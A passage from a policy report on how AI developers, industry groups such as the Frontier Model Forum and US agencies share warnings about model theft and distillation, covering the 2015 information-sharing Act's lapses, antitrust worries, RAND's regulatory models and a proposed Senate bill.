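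In June President Trump signed a broader directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Much of it concerns getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, and it calls for close partnerships with industry to do this. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also describes new partnerships to protect US companies' AI from foreign threats.

According to Mondaq, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to develop these partnerships, which include sharing threat information. Government Executive (2026) reported that the defence secretary and the director of the NSA were to work with companies on ways to stop anyone stealing, copying or tampering with advanced models. This comes closer to what developers need than NSTM-4 does, because it covers all kinds of theft and gives the job to agencies that collect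 intelligence themselves.

Companies can decline to take part. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* noted that the directive applies to "willing" firms and has a classified annex. The 120 days ran out in the autumn of 2026. Outsiders may never learn how well the partnerships work, since companies and agencies both have reasons to keep the details secret.

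### Public warnings

The government can also publish what it knows, as the NSA, CISA and the FBI did on 8 September 2026 in a joint warning about Chinese distillers. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the warning was detailed enough to show which models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests. Developers could read the warning without a security clearance, an agreement or an invitation.

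Public warnings spread quickly. Two days later, WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) passed the warning on to its members. WaterISAC is the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for American water utilities, a body through which firms in one industry exchange threat information. It marked the notice TLP:CLEAR, the label for material that anyone may pass on. Few water utilities have a model worth distilling, so the warning reached many people who had no use for it. It also reached xAI and the routing services outside the FMF, which could use it.

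The drawback of a public warning is that distillers can read it too. If the agencies publish a network address, its owner can stop using it the same day, and distillers can use a list of warning signs to decide what to disguise next. Agencies therefore tend to publish patterns that are hard to change and information they no longer need to protect, which takes time. The agencies said the Chinese campaigns had begun by late 2024, so some of the activity was more than 20 months old when the warning came out. They may well have told developers privately much earlier.

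Most earlier publications gave advice rather than news of a particular attack. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* summarised guidance from May 2025 on protecting the data that AI systems use against risks such as malicious alteration. Guidance like this can help a company avoid mistakes, but it lacks the details a security team needs to search recent logs for signs of a particular attack.

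### Britain and the European Union

Britain divides the work much as the United States does. Its AI Security Institute, the closest equivalent to CAISI, tests leading American models. For example, it built a simulated computer network to measure the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The National Cyber Security Centre deals with attacks, as CISA does. It helped to write CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), along with agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand. That guidance was for organisations that run AI systems built by others, so it was of limited use to the developers.

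The EU relies more on formal reporting. Its Code of Practice obliges signatories to report some thefts they might prefer to keep quiet. But the reports go to a regulator, the AI Office, and other developers at risk from the same thief will hear in time only if the office or the victim warns them.

Formal reporting can also discourage voluntary sharing. If mentioning a suspicion to rivals might create a legal duty to report it, a company's lawyers will advise it to say less. The Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it stays out of mandatory incident reporting altogether. That probably makes its members more candid with one another, but regulators cannot count on hearing what they share.

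### Following one warning

An invented case shows how these channels fit together. Larch, a US developer, belongs to the FMF, has an agreement with CAISI and has signed the EU Code. One Monday its security staff find 600 accounts sending variations of the same prompt, which asks Larch's model to solve programming problems and show all its working. The accounts share 40 phone numbers, and their traffic comes from nine network addresses belonging to a reseller. The reseller also has ordinary customers, so some of the conversations in Larch's file come from programmers who have nothing to do with distillation.

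Larch does not have to tell anyone. Nobody has broken into its network or touched its weights, so the reporting rules in the EU, California and New York probably don't apply. If it wants to share a warning, it has to prepare a different version for each recipient:

| Recipient | What would help | What Larch should remove first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other FMF members | Network addresses, the pattern of prompts, the way the accounts behave | Innocent customers' details and conversations; prices, sales figures and product plans |
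| CISA | The same indicators, with dates and an account of the method | Personal details that nobody needs to recognise the attack |
| CAISI | The skills the distiller is after and the model it is using | Customers' conversations, unless a few are needed as examples |
| The public | A general description of the campaign | Live indicators, and anything that reveals how Larch detected the accounts |

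The phone numbers are the best evidence that the accounts belong together, but sharing them is a problem because they are personal data. Larch and another developer could each turn the numbers into codes using the same secret key. If any codes match, the companies know that the same number appears in both sets of accounts, and neither has to show the other its customer list.

Larch sends its warning to the FMF on Wednesday. Suppose that Birch, an invented member, searches its own logs and finds 150 accounts with matching codes. Each account had looked like a busy programmer's, and Birch would not have noticed them without the warning. Birch closes the accounts and tells Larch about four network addresses that Larch had missed. This is how the exchange should work, and it could take less than a week.

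But the same reseller also has 200 accounts at Rowan, a smaller invented developer outside the FMF. Larch could telephone Rowan directly, but it would not have the FMF's legal arrangements, and a cautious lawyer might object. A routing service that carries some of the traffic knows who the real customers are, but it gets no warning either. After Larch and Birch have closed their accounts, the distiller can send more of its prompts to Rowan.

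The government may be able to supply the missing information. Suppose an intelligence agency already knows from intercepted messages that a Chinese company is paying the reseller. Before it can tell Larch, the agency has to hear about the case from CISA or CAISI, recognise the connection and, unless some of Larch's staff have security clearances, write a version that does not reveal its source. The published descriptions of these channels set no deadline for a reply. If the answer comes six months later in a public warning, the nine network addresses will probably be useless, though Larch will at least find out who was copying its model.

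Larch would find it harder to warn others if it had found an intruder or a dishonest employee instead. Fraudulent accounts are embarrassing but common, and several companies have already talked about theirs. To warn others about an employee who copied a training method, Larch might have to admit that the method exists, accuse somebody before it has proof and expose a gap in its own controls. Companies are therefore likely to share most about distillation and least about insiders, regardless of which does more damage.

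### Hardly any results are public

The organisations that run these channels have published far more about their rules than about their results. It would help to know how many warnings members sent, how often the recipients found the same attacker in their own systems, how long a warning took to arrive, and how many innocent customers lost their accounts because of a mistaken match. Hardly any such data are public for the FMF agreement, the CAISI agreements or the CISA playbook.

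FMF members have good reason to keep some details of their warnings secret. If attackers learn that a warning about a particular password theft circulated on 3 May, they can work out which operation failed and why. Yearly totals would reveal much less. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether members exchange closer to five warnings a year, which would make the FMF's agreement little more than a formality, or 5,000, which might be more than their security teams could use.

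Anthropic and other companies have sometimes seen the same distillers, which is indirect evidence that comparing records is worthwhile. In their September warning, the agencies also urged model developers, cloud providers and routing services to share more intelligence, presumably because they thought the existing exchange was inadequate.

### New schemes mostly serve the users of AI

The government has announced three further schemes that could be used to share information about attacks. All three are mainly for organisations that use AI or might be attacked by someone using it. Protecting AI developers' own secrets is at most a secondary aim.

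The oldest of the three is the planned AI-ISAC. The White House called for it in its July 2025 AI Action Plan and gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director. Other ISACs each serve one industry, such as water or finance, but this one would be for a technology that every industry uses. According to Cybersecurity Dive, its stated purpose was to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, which includes power grids, hospitals and banks.

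The AI-ISAC could also serve developers. The Hindustan Times reported that the administration wanted it partly to help companies resist distillation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommended an AI-ISAC through which developers and national security agencies would exchange intelligence. They were mostly worried about attackers who secretly alter a model, but the same exchange would help against theft. A centre for thousands of hospitals and utilities would have to work differently, sending simple warnings widely, whereas a small group of developers could discuss sensitive details of an unfinished investigation.

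The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened. The latest official news seems to date from 3 February 2026, when Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that a draft memo was still circulating within the government. He knew of no date for completing it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were considering several options and did not want to duplicate anything the industry already had.

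The FMF's agreement is the existing arrangement that a new institution would be most likely to duplicate. Meserole argued in June that the government should build on existing channels, because trusted relationships take time to form and a new institution would be slower. He has a point, but he runs one of those channels. His argument is stronger for the six companies in the FMF than for the developers, cloud firms and suppliers outside it.

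The second scheme opened in July 2026, when the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities run jointly by the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. AI models can now find software flaws so quickly that several organisations may waste effort on the same one. CNN's Gold reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that Gold Eagle was meant to let them compare their findings and check that each flaw is real. Under the plan, engineers from industry and government would then decide which flaws are most urgent and fix them.

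AI companies take part in Gold Eagle largely by supplying models that can find software flaws. They also benefit from it, because their own systems depend on open-source code, and an intruder could exploit a flaw in that code to reach a model's weights. But a clearinghouse for software flaws has no obvious place for a warning about fraudulent accounts, a bribed engineer or an email campaign against AI researchers. The White House declined to name the companies involved, so outsiders cannot check which developers belong.

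On 4 October President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups. The task force could give developers a single place to report warnings and could press the intelligence agencies for quick replies, or it could add another office that developers have to notify.

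CISA has been missing from public discussion of the task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that experts thought its absence could make it harder for the group to work with the operators of critical infrastructure. CISA may be involved privately. It published the playbook and would receive Larch's report, so if the task force works without it, someone will have to make sure that a warning sent to CISA also reaches the officials who now coordinate with AI companies.

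## Evidence from older schemes for sharing cyber-threat information

The sharing schemes for AI developers are too new to have a track record. American companies have exchanged warnings about ordinary cyberattacks for much longer, and government auditors have measured some of the results. The law that protects this exchange, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, has lapsed twice, which gives a rough test of whether companies share less without it.

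### What the 2015 Act protects

A company that warns others about an attack takes legal risks. Customers might sue it for passing on their data, and wiretapping law restricts how it can monitor traffic. A regulator could treat the warning as an admission of poor security. If the company warns a close rival, someone might accuse the two of collusion.

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce US antitrust law, tried to ease fears of collusion charges. They said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, because technical details of an attack reveal little about prices or business plans. But the statement only described how the two agencies intended to use their powers. It did not bind the courts or prevent private companies and state attorneys general from suing, and it did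 not address privacy or wiretapping claims.

Congress passed an Act with stronger protection in December 2015. It shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share threat indicators with the government or one another, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Act also exempts what they share from public disclosure rules. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* noted that it protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break surveillance law.

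The Act defines a threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify a threat. This includes signs that someone is probing a network, security flaws and ways to exploit them, and tricks that get employees to let an attacker in. It also includes descriptions of the harm an attack caused, such as which data the attacker removed.

To qualify for the liability protection, a company must first remove any personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. If it shares with the government, it generally must also use the Department of Homeland Security's channel, so an informal email to CAISI might not qualify. The Act does not permit rivals to exchange prices, customer lists or competitive plans, and it does not require anyone to share information.

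### Which AI leaks it covers

The Act clearly covers an intrusion into a developer's network. The developer could share the attacker's network addresses, malicious code and methods, and a description of the stolen files. It could also share evidence of attacks on other organisations. CNAS (2026) gives the example of an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model for 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic discovered the campaign through its own monitoring.

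Distillation is harder to fit under the Act. A threat must involve an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a computer system or the information on it, and an action that only violates consumer terms of service does not count. As with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a distiller who pays for an account can argue that its access was authorised. A developer could reply that a business contract is not a consumer agreement, and that opening thousands of accounts under false names is more than a breach of terms.

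The answers below follow from the Act's wording, not from court rulings:

| Leak | Does the Act protect a warning about it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hacker copies weights from the developer's network | Yes | This is unauthorised access to a computer system |
| An attacker emails staff to trick them out of their passwords | Yes | The definition includes tricks of this kind |
| Someone uses stolen access keys to query a model | Probably | The user has no permission to use the account |
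| An employee uploads secret files to a personal account | Probably, for the technical details | The copying happens on a computer system, but naming a suspect could lead to other legal claims |
| A distiller uses disguised accounts | Doubtful | The deception helps the developer's case, but the distiller pays for the answers |
| A distiller uses accounts in its own name | Probably not | The distiller may have broken only a contract |
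| A former employee describes a method to a new employer | No | Nobody has attacked a computer system |

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that the Act's existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI needs, but that Congress should add distillation. AI developers' caution also suggests that the coverage is unclear. The Act was in force in April 2026, when people familiar with the FMF's work on distillation said that companies were still holding back because of uncertainty about antitrust law.

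### The rise and fall of automated sharing

CISA created its Automated Indicator Sharing programme in 2016 so that organisations could exchange machine-readable indicators in real time, according to the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists. If one participant reports a malicious network address, the others' security software can block it without waiting for a person to read a warning.

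The Homeland Security department's inspector general found in 2020 and 2022 that the programme was growing but that the quality of its information needed to improve (DHS OIG 2020; DHS OIG 2022). The inspector general's 2024 audit, reported by The Record, found a steep decline.

| Years | Participants | Indicators | Other findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017–2018 | Increased | Increased | CISA needed system upgrades and more staff for training and outreach |
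| 2019–2020 | Federal participants up more than 15%, others up 13% | Increased, by CISA's own account | Limited progress on quality |
| 2020–2022 | Fell from 304 to 135 | Fell by 93% | CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supplied data |

Most of the fall in volume occurred because a major federal agency stopped supplying indicators over unspecified security concerns. If every participant had contributed equally, losing 56 per cent of them would have cut the volume by 56 per cent, not 93 per cent. Outreach was also a problem, as the title of FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* suggests. A lack of legal protection cannot explain the decline, because the Act was in force throughout.

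The number of indicators is a poor measure of success. After the 2022 audit, the inspector general recommended that CISA set up a formal process to verify its count. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024) reported that the same audit found the shared information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". For instance, a network address is of limited use to a security team that doesn't know what the attacker did with it or when. Blocking the address could also cut off innocent users if it belongs to a shared service.

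The next audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), covered 2023 and 2024 and was published days before the Act was due to expire. It found that CISA had met the Act's requirements but had not settled the programme's future. HSToday's *OIG* noted that CISA had kept its guidance in place and classified indicators properly. An agency can do all this without sending companies information they can use.

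Other reviews were more favourable. According to Mondaq, the inspectors general of the intelligence community and six departments jointly found that sharing under the Act had been adequate, though barriers remained. One barrier is that some indicators are held in classified systems. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that CISA planned to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of these indicators. GAO also said that CISA had improved its sharing tool to deal with problems of quality and timeliness.

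Three years later, the complaints persisted. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 20 November, drew on a multi-day meeting of experts from government, industry and universities. Several named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and GAO listed better sharing of threat information among 16 options for policymakers. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the experts thought uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. They also said threats specific to AI were difficult to report under a law older than generative AI. The experts gave informed opinions, not measurements, and GAO mainly studied how organisations use AI to defend themselves rather than how developers protect their models.

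### Does sharing prevent break-ins?

The audits' figures on participants and indicators do not show how many attacks the programme stopped. It is also hard to tell whether joining an ISAC makes a company safer, because members may be better at noticing break-ins.

Suppose that 20 in every 100 ISAC members suffer a break-in each year, compared with 25 in every 100 similar non-members. If members detect 90 per cent of their break-ins and non-members detect 60 per cent, 18 break-ins will be recorded per 100 members and 15 per 100 non-members. Membership would appear to make companies less safe even though it had helped. Membership can also appear more helpful than it is, because companies that join may already spend more on security.

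A fairer study would follow companies before and after they joined, and compare them with similar companies that joined later. Researchers could also measure the benefits of sharing more directly, such as by recording how long members take to block an attack after another member reports it. AI developers could collect that figure themselves without publishing the details of any attack.

### What happened when the Act lapsed

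The Act's protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Companies could still share information during the lapses, but the Act did not protect anything newly shared. If companies need legal protection to share, sharing should have dropped sharply, at least during the six-week lapse.

Threat Beat's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) recalled that experts had predicted sharing would stop altogether. Some companies said beforehand that they would continue, while others would not say whether they would. The article, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued for a long-term renewal.

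The best available observation comes from Daniel, who told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension of the Act. He wants Congress to renew the Act, so he had no obvious reason to play down the damage. But his members joined the Cyber Threat Alliance to share, so they may be more committed to it than most companies. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, and those already sharing from doing more.

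This test has other weaknesses. The first lapse coincided with a partial government shutdown, which could have disrupted sharing with federal agencies even if the law had stayed in force. Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill to restore the protections retroactively, so companies that kept sharing could hope to be covered later. The second lapse began on a Saturday and lasted only three days, hardly long enough for a company to change its policy. Daniel also said that CISA was issuing fewer alerts because it had less money and fewer staff, so a drop in government warnings need not have been due to the lapses.

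The evidence counts against the prediction that sharing would collapse, but it cannot rule out a smaller decline. Companies may have kept sending routine network addresses while their lawyers held back more sensitive reports. Researchers would need counts of each kind of warning before, during and after the lapse to detect that. The FMF does not publish such counts, so researchers cannot use its members' behaviour in those six weeks as evidence.

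### The councils that lost their legal shield

The clearest reported case of companies withholding information came after the government removed a protection separate from the 2015 Act. Since 2006, federal agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure had discussed sensitive weaknesses through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), whose meetings were exempt from federal rules on open meetings and public records. These discussions could cover more than the indicators that the 2015 Act protects.

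The Department of Homeland Security closed CIPAC in March 2025, more than six months before the Act first lapsed. Oil and gas leaders then refused to give the government the findings of a cybersecurity working group and cancelled a spring meeting because they no longer knew what they could safely share. Threat Beat also reported that industry and former officials had warned that frank conversations had become less common.

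About 15 months after closing CIPAC, the department opened a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It restored a formal channel for government and industry to discuss physical and cyber threats, but its founding document leaves out CIPAC's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government had to deal with the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

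It is less clear how much legal protection CIPAC gave. Threat Beat's description emphasises confidentiality, which makes it harder for a potential opponent to find evidence for a lawsuit but does not forbid one. Still, the oil and gas companies' reaction shows that doubt about the rules can be enough to stop a meeting. AI developers would have similar worries about discussing an unfinished investigation with officials, and ANCHOR-CI as it stands would not remove those worries.

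### Renewal before 11 December

The Act's current term ends on 11 December 2026. In September, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Congress had attached the latest extension to a short-term funding package. By the end of November, Congress had not agreed on what would follow.

Most of the disagreement is about speech on social media rather than cyber threats. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, will accept a long-term renewal only if it also stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, wants a ten-year extension without that condition.

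Congress could bypass the committee by renewing the Act through the annual defence bill. Section 1706 of the House version, passed in July, would renew the Act through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to remain able to share indicators in real time. The Senate failed to open debate on its own defence bill, also in July. MeriTalk reported that 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep section 1706. The associations argued that companies share faster when they are certain of the law, but this is a prediction, like the warnings before the first lapse. Even if section 1706 becomes law, a definition of AI would not by itself settle whether distillation counts as a threat.

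Another short extension may be more likely. By 30 November, a further stopgap funding measure appeared inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, and the White House had suggested one that could run until 31 March 2027. If Congress again ties the Act to government funding, companies will be protected for a few more months and then face the same uncertainty.

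On 12 November the administration's AI task force discussed how critical infrastructure firms could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reported. The Act was in force at the time, so officials evidently thought its protections had not fully removed that fear.

### What carries over to a few rival developers

The most relevant lesson for AI developers is probably that a sharing scheme can depend on one large supplier. CISA's programme lost most of its indicators even though more than 100 participants remained. The FMF has six members. If the one with the best detection team stopped contributing, even without formally leaving, the others could lose most of what they learn through the agreement.

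A small group of AI developers should find it easier to maintain the quality of shared information. They run similar services and often face the same distillers, whereas CISA's programme sent indicators to organisations with very different systems and needs.

Anonymity protects companies less in a small group. CISA can remove a company's name before passing on an indicator, and with hundreds of participants, the others may be unable to guess the source. Among six AI developers, a description of the targeted product could identify the victim. The FMF's limits on how members may use a warning therefore protect the victim more than removing its name would.

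Antitrust law also matters more to AI developers than to most users of the older schemes. A bank and a hospital that exchange threat indicators do not compete, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to the same customers. If all three discussed a reseller and then closed its accounts on the same day, the reseller might accuse them of a boycott, which the 2015 Act does not permit. They would be safer sharing the evidence and deciding separately what to do about the accounts.

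If Daniel's impression is right, legal uncertainty may do more to keep new members out than to stop existing ones from sharing. The six FMF members have already paid lawyers to draft an agreement and have built up some trust. A smaller developer or a routing service would have to take on the legal work and the risk before receiving any useful warnings. Short renewals of the Act are therefore a particular problem for the FMF's plan to share with companies outside its membership.

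The AI developers' agreement also lacks an outside auditor. The public knows about the decline of CISA's programme because an inspector general counted its participants and indicators. If FMF members gradually stopped sending one another useful warnings, nobody outside the group would have the figures to detect it.

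## Proposals for dividing the work between firms and governments

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that its members had discussed how to recognise distillation but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He said antitrust law had made them cautious even about discussing how to recognise it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites his testimony in support of a bill that would protect such talks.

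### What rivals are afraid to do together

US antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. Protecting public safety may not be enough to justify an agreement under this test. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

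Developers need to compare account data to find a distiller that has spread its prompts across several services. But data on what customers spend, what they use models for and when they changed supplier would be as useful to sales teams as to security teams. If the developers' prices later rose or fell together, a plaintiff could cite the data sharing as evidence of collusion.

Agreeing on countermeasures is riskier. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to limit new customers to 1,000 questions a day. The limit would slow distillers, but an honest business that needed 5,000 could no longer turn to one company when the other refused. The legal danger comes from the agreement, since each company can lawfully set the same limit on its own.

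The most ambitious proposal is for developers to coordinate the release of new models. A developer could offer a powerful model only to trusted customers at first, which would delay distillation. But if a competitor put a comparable model on general sale, Chinese companies could distil that one, so the plan works only if all the leading developers limit access in this way. Just Security's contributors point out that such coordination could look like an agreement to restrict output, which courts may condemn without considering the reasons for it.

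### Law, caution or rivalry?

Antitrust officials have mostly said that the law already allows cooperation on security. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September 2026, offered to meet any leading developer with a specific concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance.

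Officials had been less reassuring in the spring. When asked about the joint effort by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against Chinese copying, Omeed Assefi, then the division's acting head, declined to comment on it directly but said that collaboration in AI was "certainly something that we monitor", as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported. A company lawyer reading that in April would have had good reason to advise caution.

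In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also withdrew general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that dated from 2000. A company can still ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan. According to Just Security, an answer often takes months, whereas MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model in less than a day.

Even friendly officials cannot stop a private lawsuit. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court, as the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported. Six days earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay that called on the industry to slow down for safety, and the heads of the other three firms had publicly agreed. The plaintiffs claim that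 this amounted to an illegal pact that would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

The companies disagree about how much joint safety work antitrust law prevents. Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that talks with Anthropic and Google had been under way for several weeks and required no waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same law, so they must differ at least partly in how much risk they will accept or in what they want to do. An antitrust lawyer also argues, in Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

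Rivalry also explains some of the silence. Just Security's contributors blame antitrust law for most of it, but accept that competition and personal feuds may limit cooperation. xAI spent nine months suing OpenAI over trade secrets, and would probably have hesitated to send OpenAI a list of its own weaknesses whatever the antitrust rules.

The law therefore gives firms little reason to avoid exchanging network addresses and attack methods, which officials have treated as low-risk since 2014. It gives them more reason to keep their customer records separate. Joint limits on service and coordinated delays carry a real legal risk, which a letter from a sympathetic official would only partly remove.

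### RAND's four models

Antitrust reform would make it easier for developers to help one another, but it would not oblige any of them to protect their models. Mitch and colleagues looked at how the United States enforces security in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. From seven such schemes and a set of interviews, they developed four models for AI, which they rated as follows:

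| Model | Who sets the rules | Security achieved | Likelihood that developers comply | Burden on developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-regulation with closer cooperation | Each developer, with voluntary help from government | Low | Low | Low |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | The government, as a customer | Medium | Medium | Medium |
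| Government-enforced standards | A regulator that Congress creates | High | High | High |

The first model is close to what the United States has now, but with more government help. Developers would get better access to intelligence, the government's own penetration testers and its system for vetting staff. Accepting this help would be voluntary. A developer that already cares about security could become much safer this way, but one that prefers to spend the money on computing power would carry on as before.

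Under industry certification, developers would write common rules, pay outside auditors to check compliance and publish a list of the companies that passed. Engineers might respect rules written by their own colleagues, and the rules would probably suit the way AI companies work. But a consortium that set a demanding standard could lose members. RAND found that even the industry-run schemes for electricity and payment cards depend on government-authorised powers. Without such powers, an AI consortium could do little to a member that broke the rules beyond embarrassing it.

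In the third approach, the government would use its buying power. An agency could use an AI model only if the developer had met security rules that varied with the sensitivity of the work. A developer that fell short would lose its authorisation. The White House could start this without a new law by changing federal purchasing rules. But a developer with plenty of private customers can refuse the terms, and RAND expects the government to soften them to keep suppliers interested.

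RAND thinks government-enforced standards are the only model that could oblige every high-risk developer to defend itself against states. Under this model, Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator with power over three tiers of developer. The top tier would be developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They would have to show that they could keep a sophisticated state from copying their weights, and government hackers would test their defences. All covered developers would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours, even if no one was harmed.

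A developer that failed an inspection would first get time to fix the problem, for example 30 days for a critical failure. After that, RAND suggests fines starting at $10 million for the worst cases, with perhaps $5 million more for each further day, up to a share of annual revenue such as 2 per cent. For a developer with $3 billion in revenue, the cap would be $60 million, which the fines would reach after ten further days. The regulator would then need its other main power, to halt training or deployment until the developer complies.

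Dividing developers by computing power is simple, but the thresholds would soon be out of date. If training methods keep improving at their recent pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today could take an eighth of that in two years. It would then fall into the middle tier, where developers have no duty to stop attacks by states. RAND would let the regulator's board set the thresholds, so the board could lower them, but each reduction would bring in more and smaller companies.

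RAND's ratings are informed guesses about schemes that do not exist. The researchers do not recommend one, because they think the choice depends on how dangerous advanced AI is. Someone who expects a stolen model to cause a catastrophe has reason to accept the burden of the strictest scheme, while someone who sees theft mainly as a commercial loss may prefer to leave security to the companies. The ratings also assume a competent regulator, and CISA's recent loss of staff shows that Congress can give an agency duties without keeping enough people to carry them out.

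### A defence for companies that cooperate

The bill that Just Security's contributors support would leave the companies in charge. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July, and a bipartisan group introduced it in the House on the same day. It would let two or more organisations outside the federal government exchange information and assistance about six kinds of risk:

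- the theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an organisation that one of them owns, controls or directs, if this seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system
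- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of those dangers
- weak protection against unauthorised access, if the access creates one of those dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office claims that companies have legal protection for sharing information about cyber threats but not about AI threats. This is slightly overstated, since the 2015 information-sharing Act already covers sharing information about a break-in at an AI developer. The new bill would help most with distillation, because its definition of unauthorised access expressly includes systematically questioning a model to copy its abilities.

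It would not cover every distiller. Most of the companies that the US agencies accused in September are private firms, and the agencies said only that the Chinese government probably knew what they were doing, which is different from controlling them. A court might still accept that developers were dealing with the "potential" (the bill's word) for state-directed copying, but a cautious lawyer would notice that difference. Copying by an American start-up would count only if it created one of the other dangers.

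The July bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit a model. In June Representative Bob Latta proposed an earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, that covered only exchanges of information for coordinating such delays. Under the July bill, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for permission, so they could in principle act the same day.

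Applied to particular cases, the wording seems to give these results:

| What two developers might do | Would the bill protect them? |
| --- | --- |
| Exchange network addresses that a state-controlled distiller uses | Yes, if they use the information only for security |
| Tell each other what prices the distiller paid | No, because the bill excludes price and cost information |
| Agree to close the distiller's accounts | Possibly, as a limit on the use of AI, if they notify the Justice Department first |
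| Agree to delay a model that could help someone build a weapon | Yes, with prior notice, if that danger is the real reason |
| Agree to block an American start-up that copies their models | Probably not |

The third row is uncertain because the bill's clause on exchanging information excludes boycotts from protection, but its clause on joint limits does not repeat the exclusion. Congress could easily clear this up and should, since closing accounts is the most obvious response to a distiller.

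The bill gives companies an affirmative defence, not immunity, so a plaintiff could still sue. The company would then have to show it was more likely than not that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct served any other purpose. That could be difficult in cases of distillation, because a developer that stops a rival from copying its model protects both national security and its own profits, and a plaintiff would surely cite profit as another purpose.

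The legal defence is also limited to antitrust claims. If a developer passed a customer's conversations to a competitor, the customer could still sue under privacy law.

### Sanctions, standards and compulsory reports

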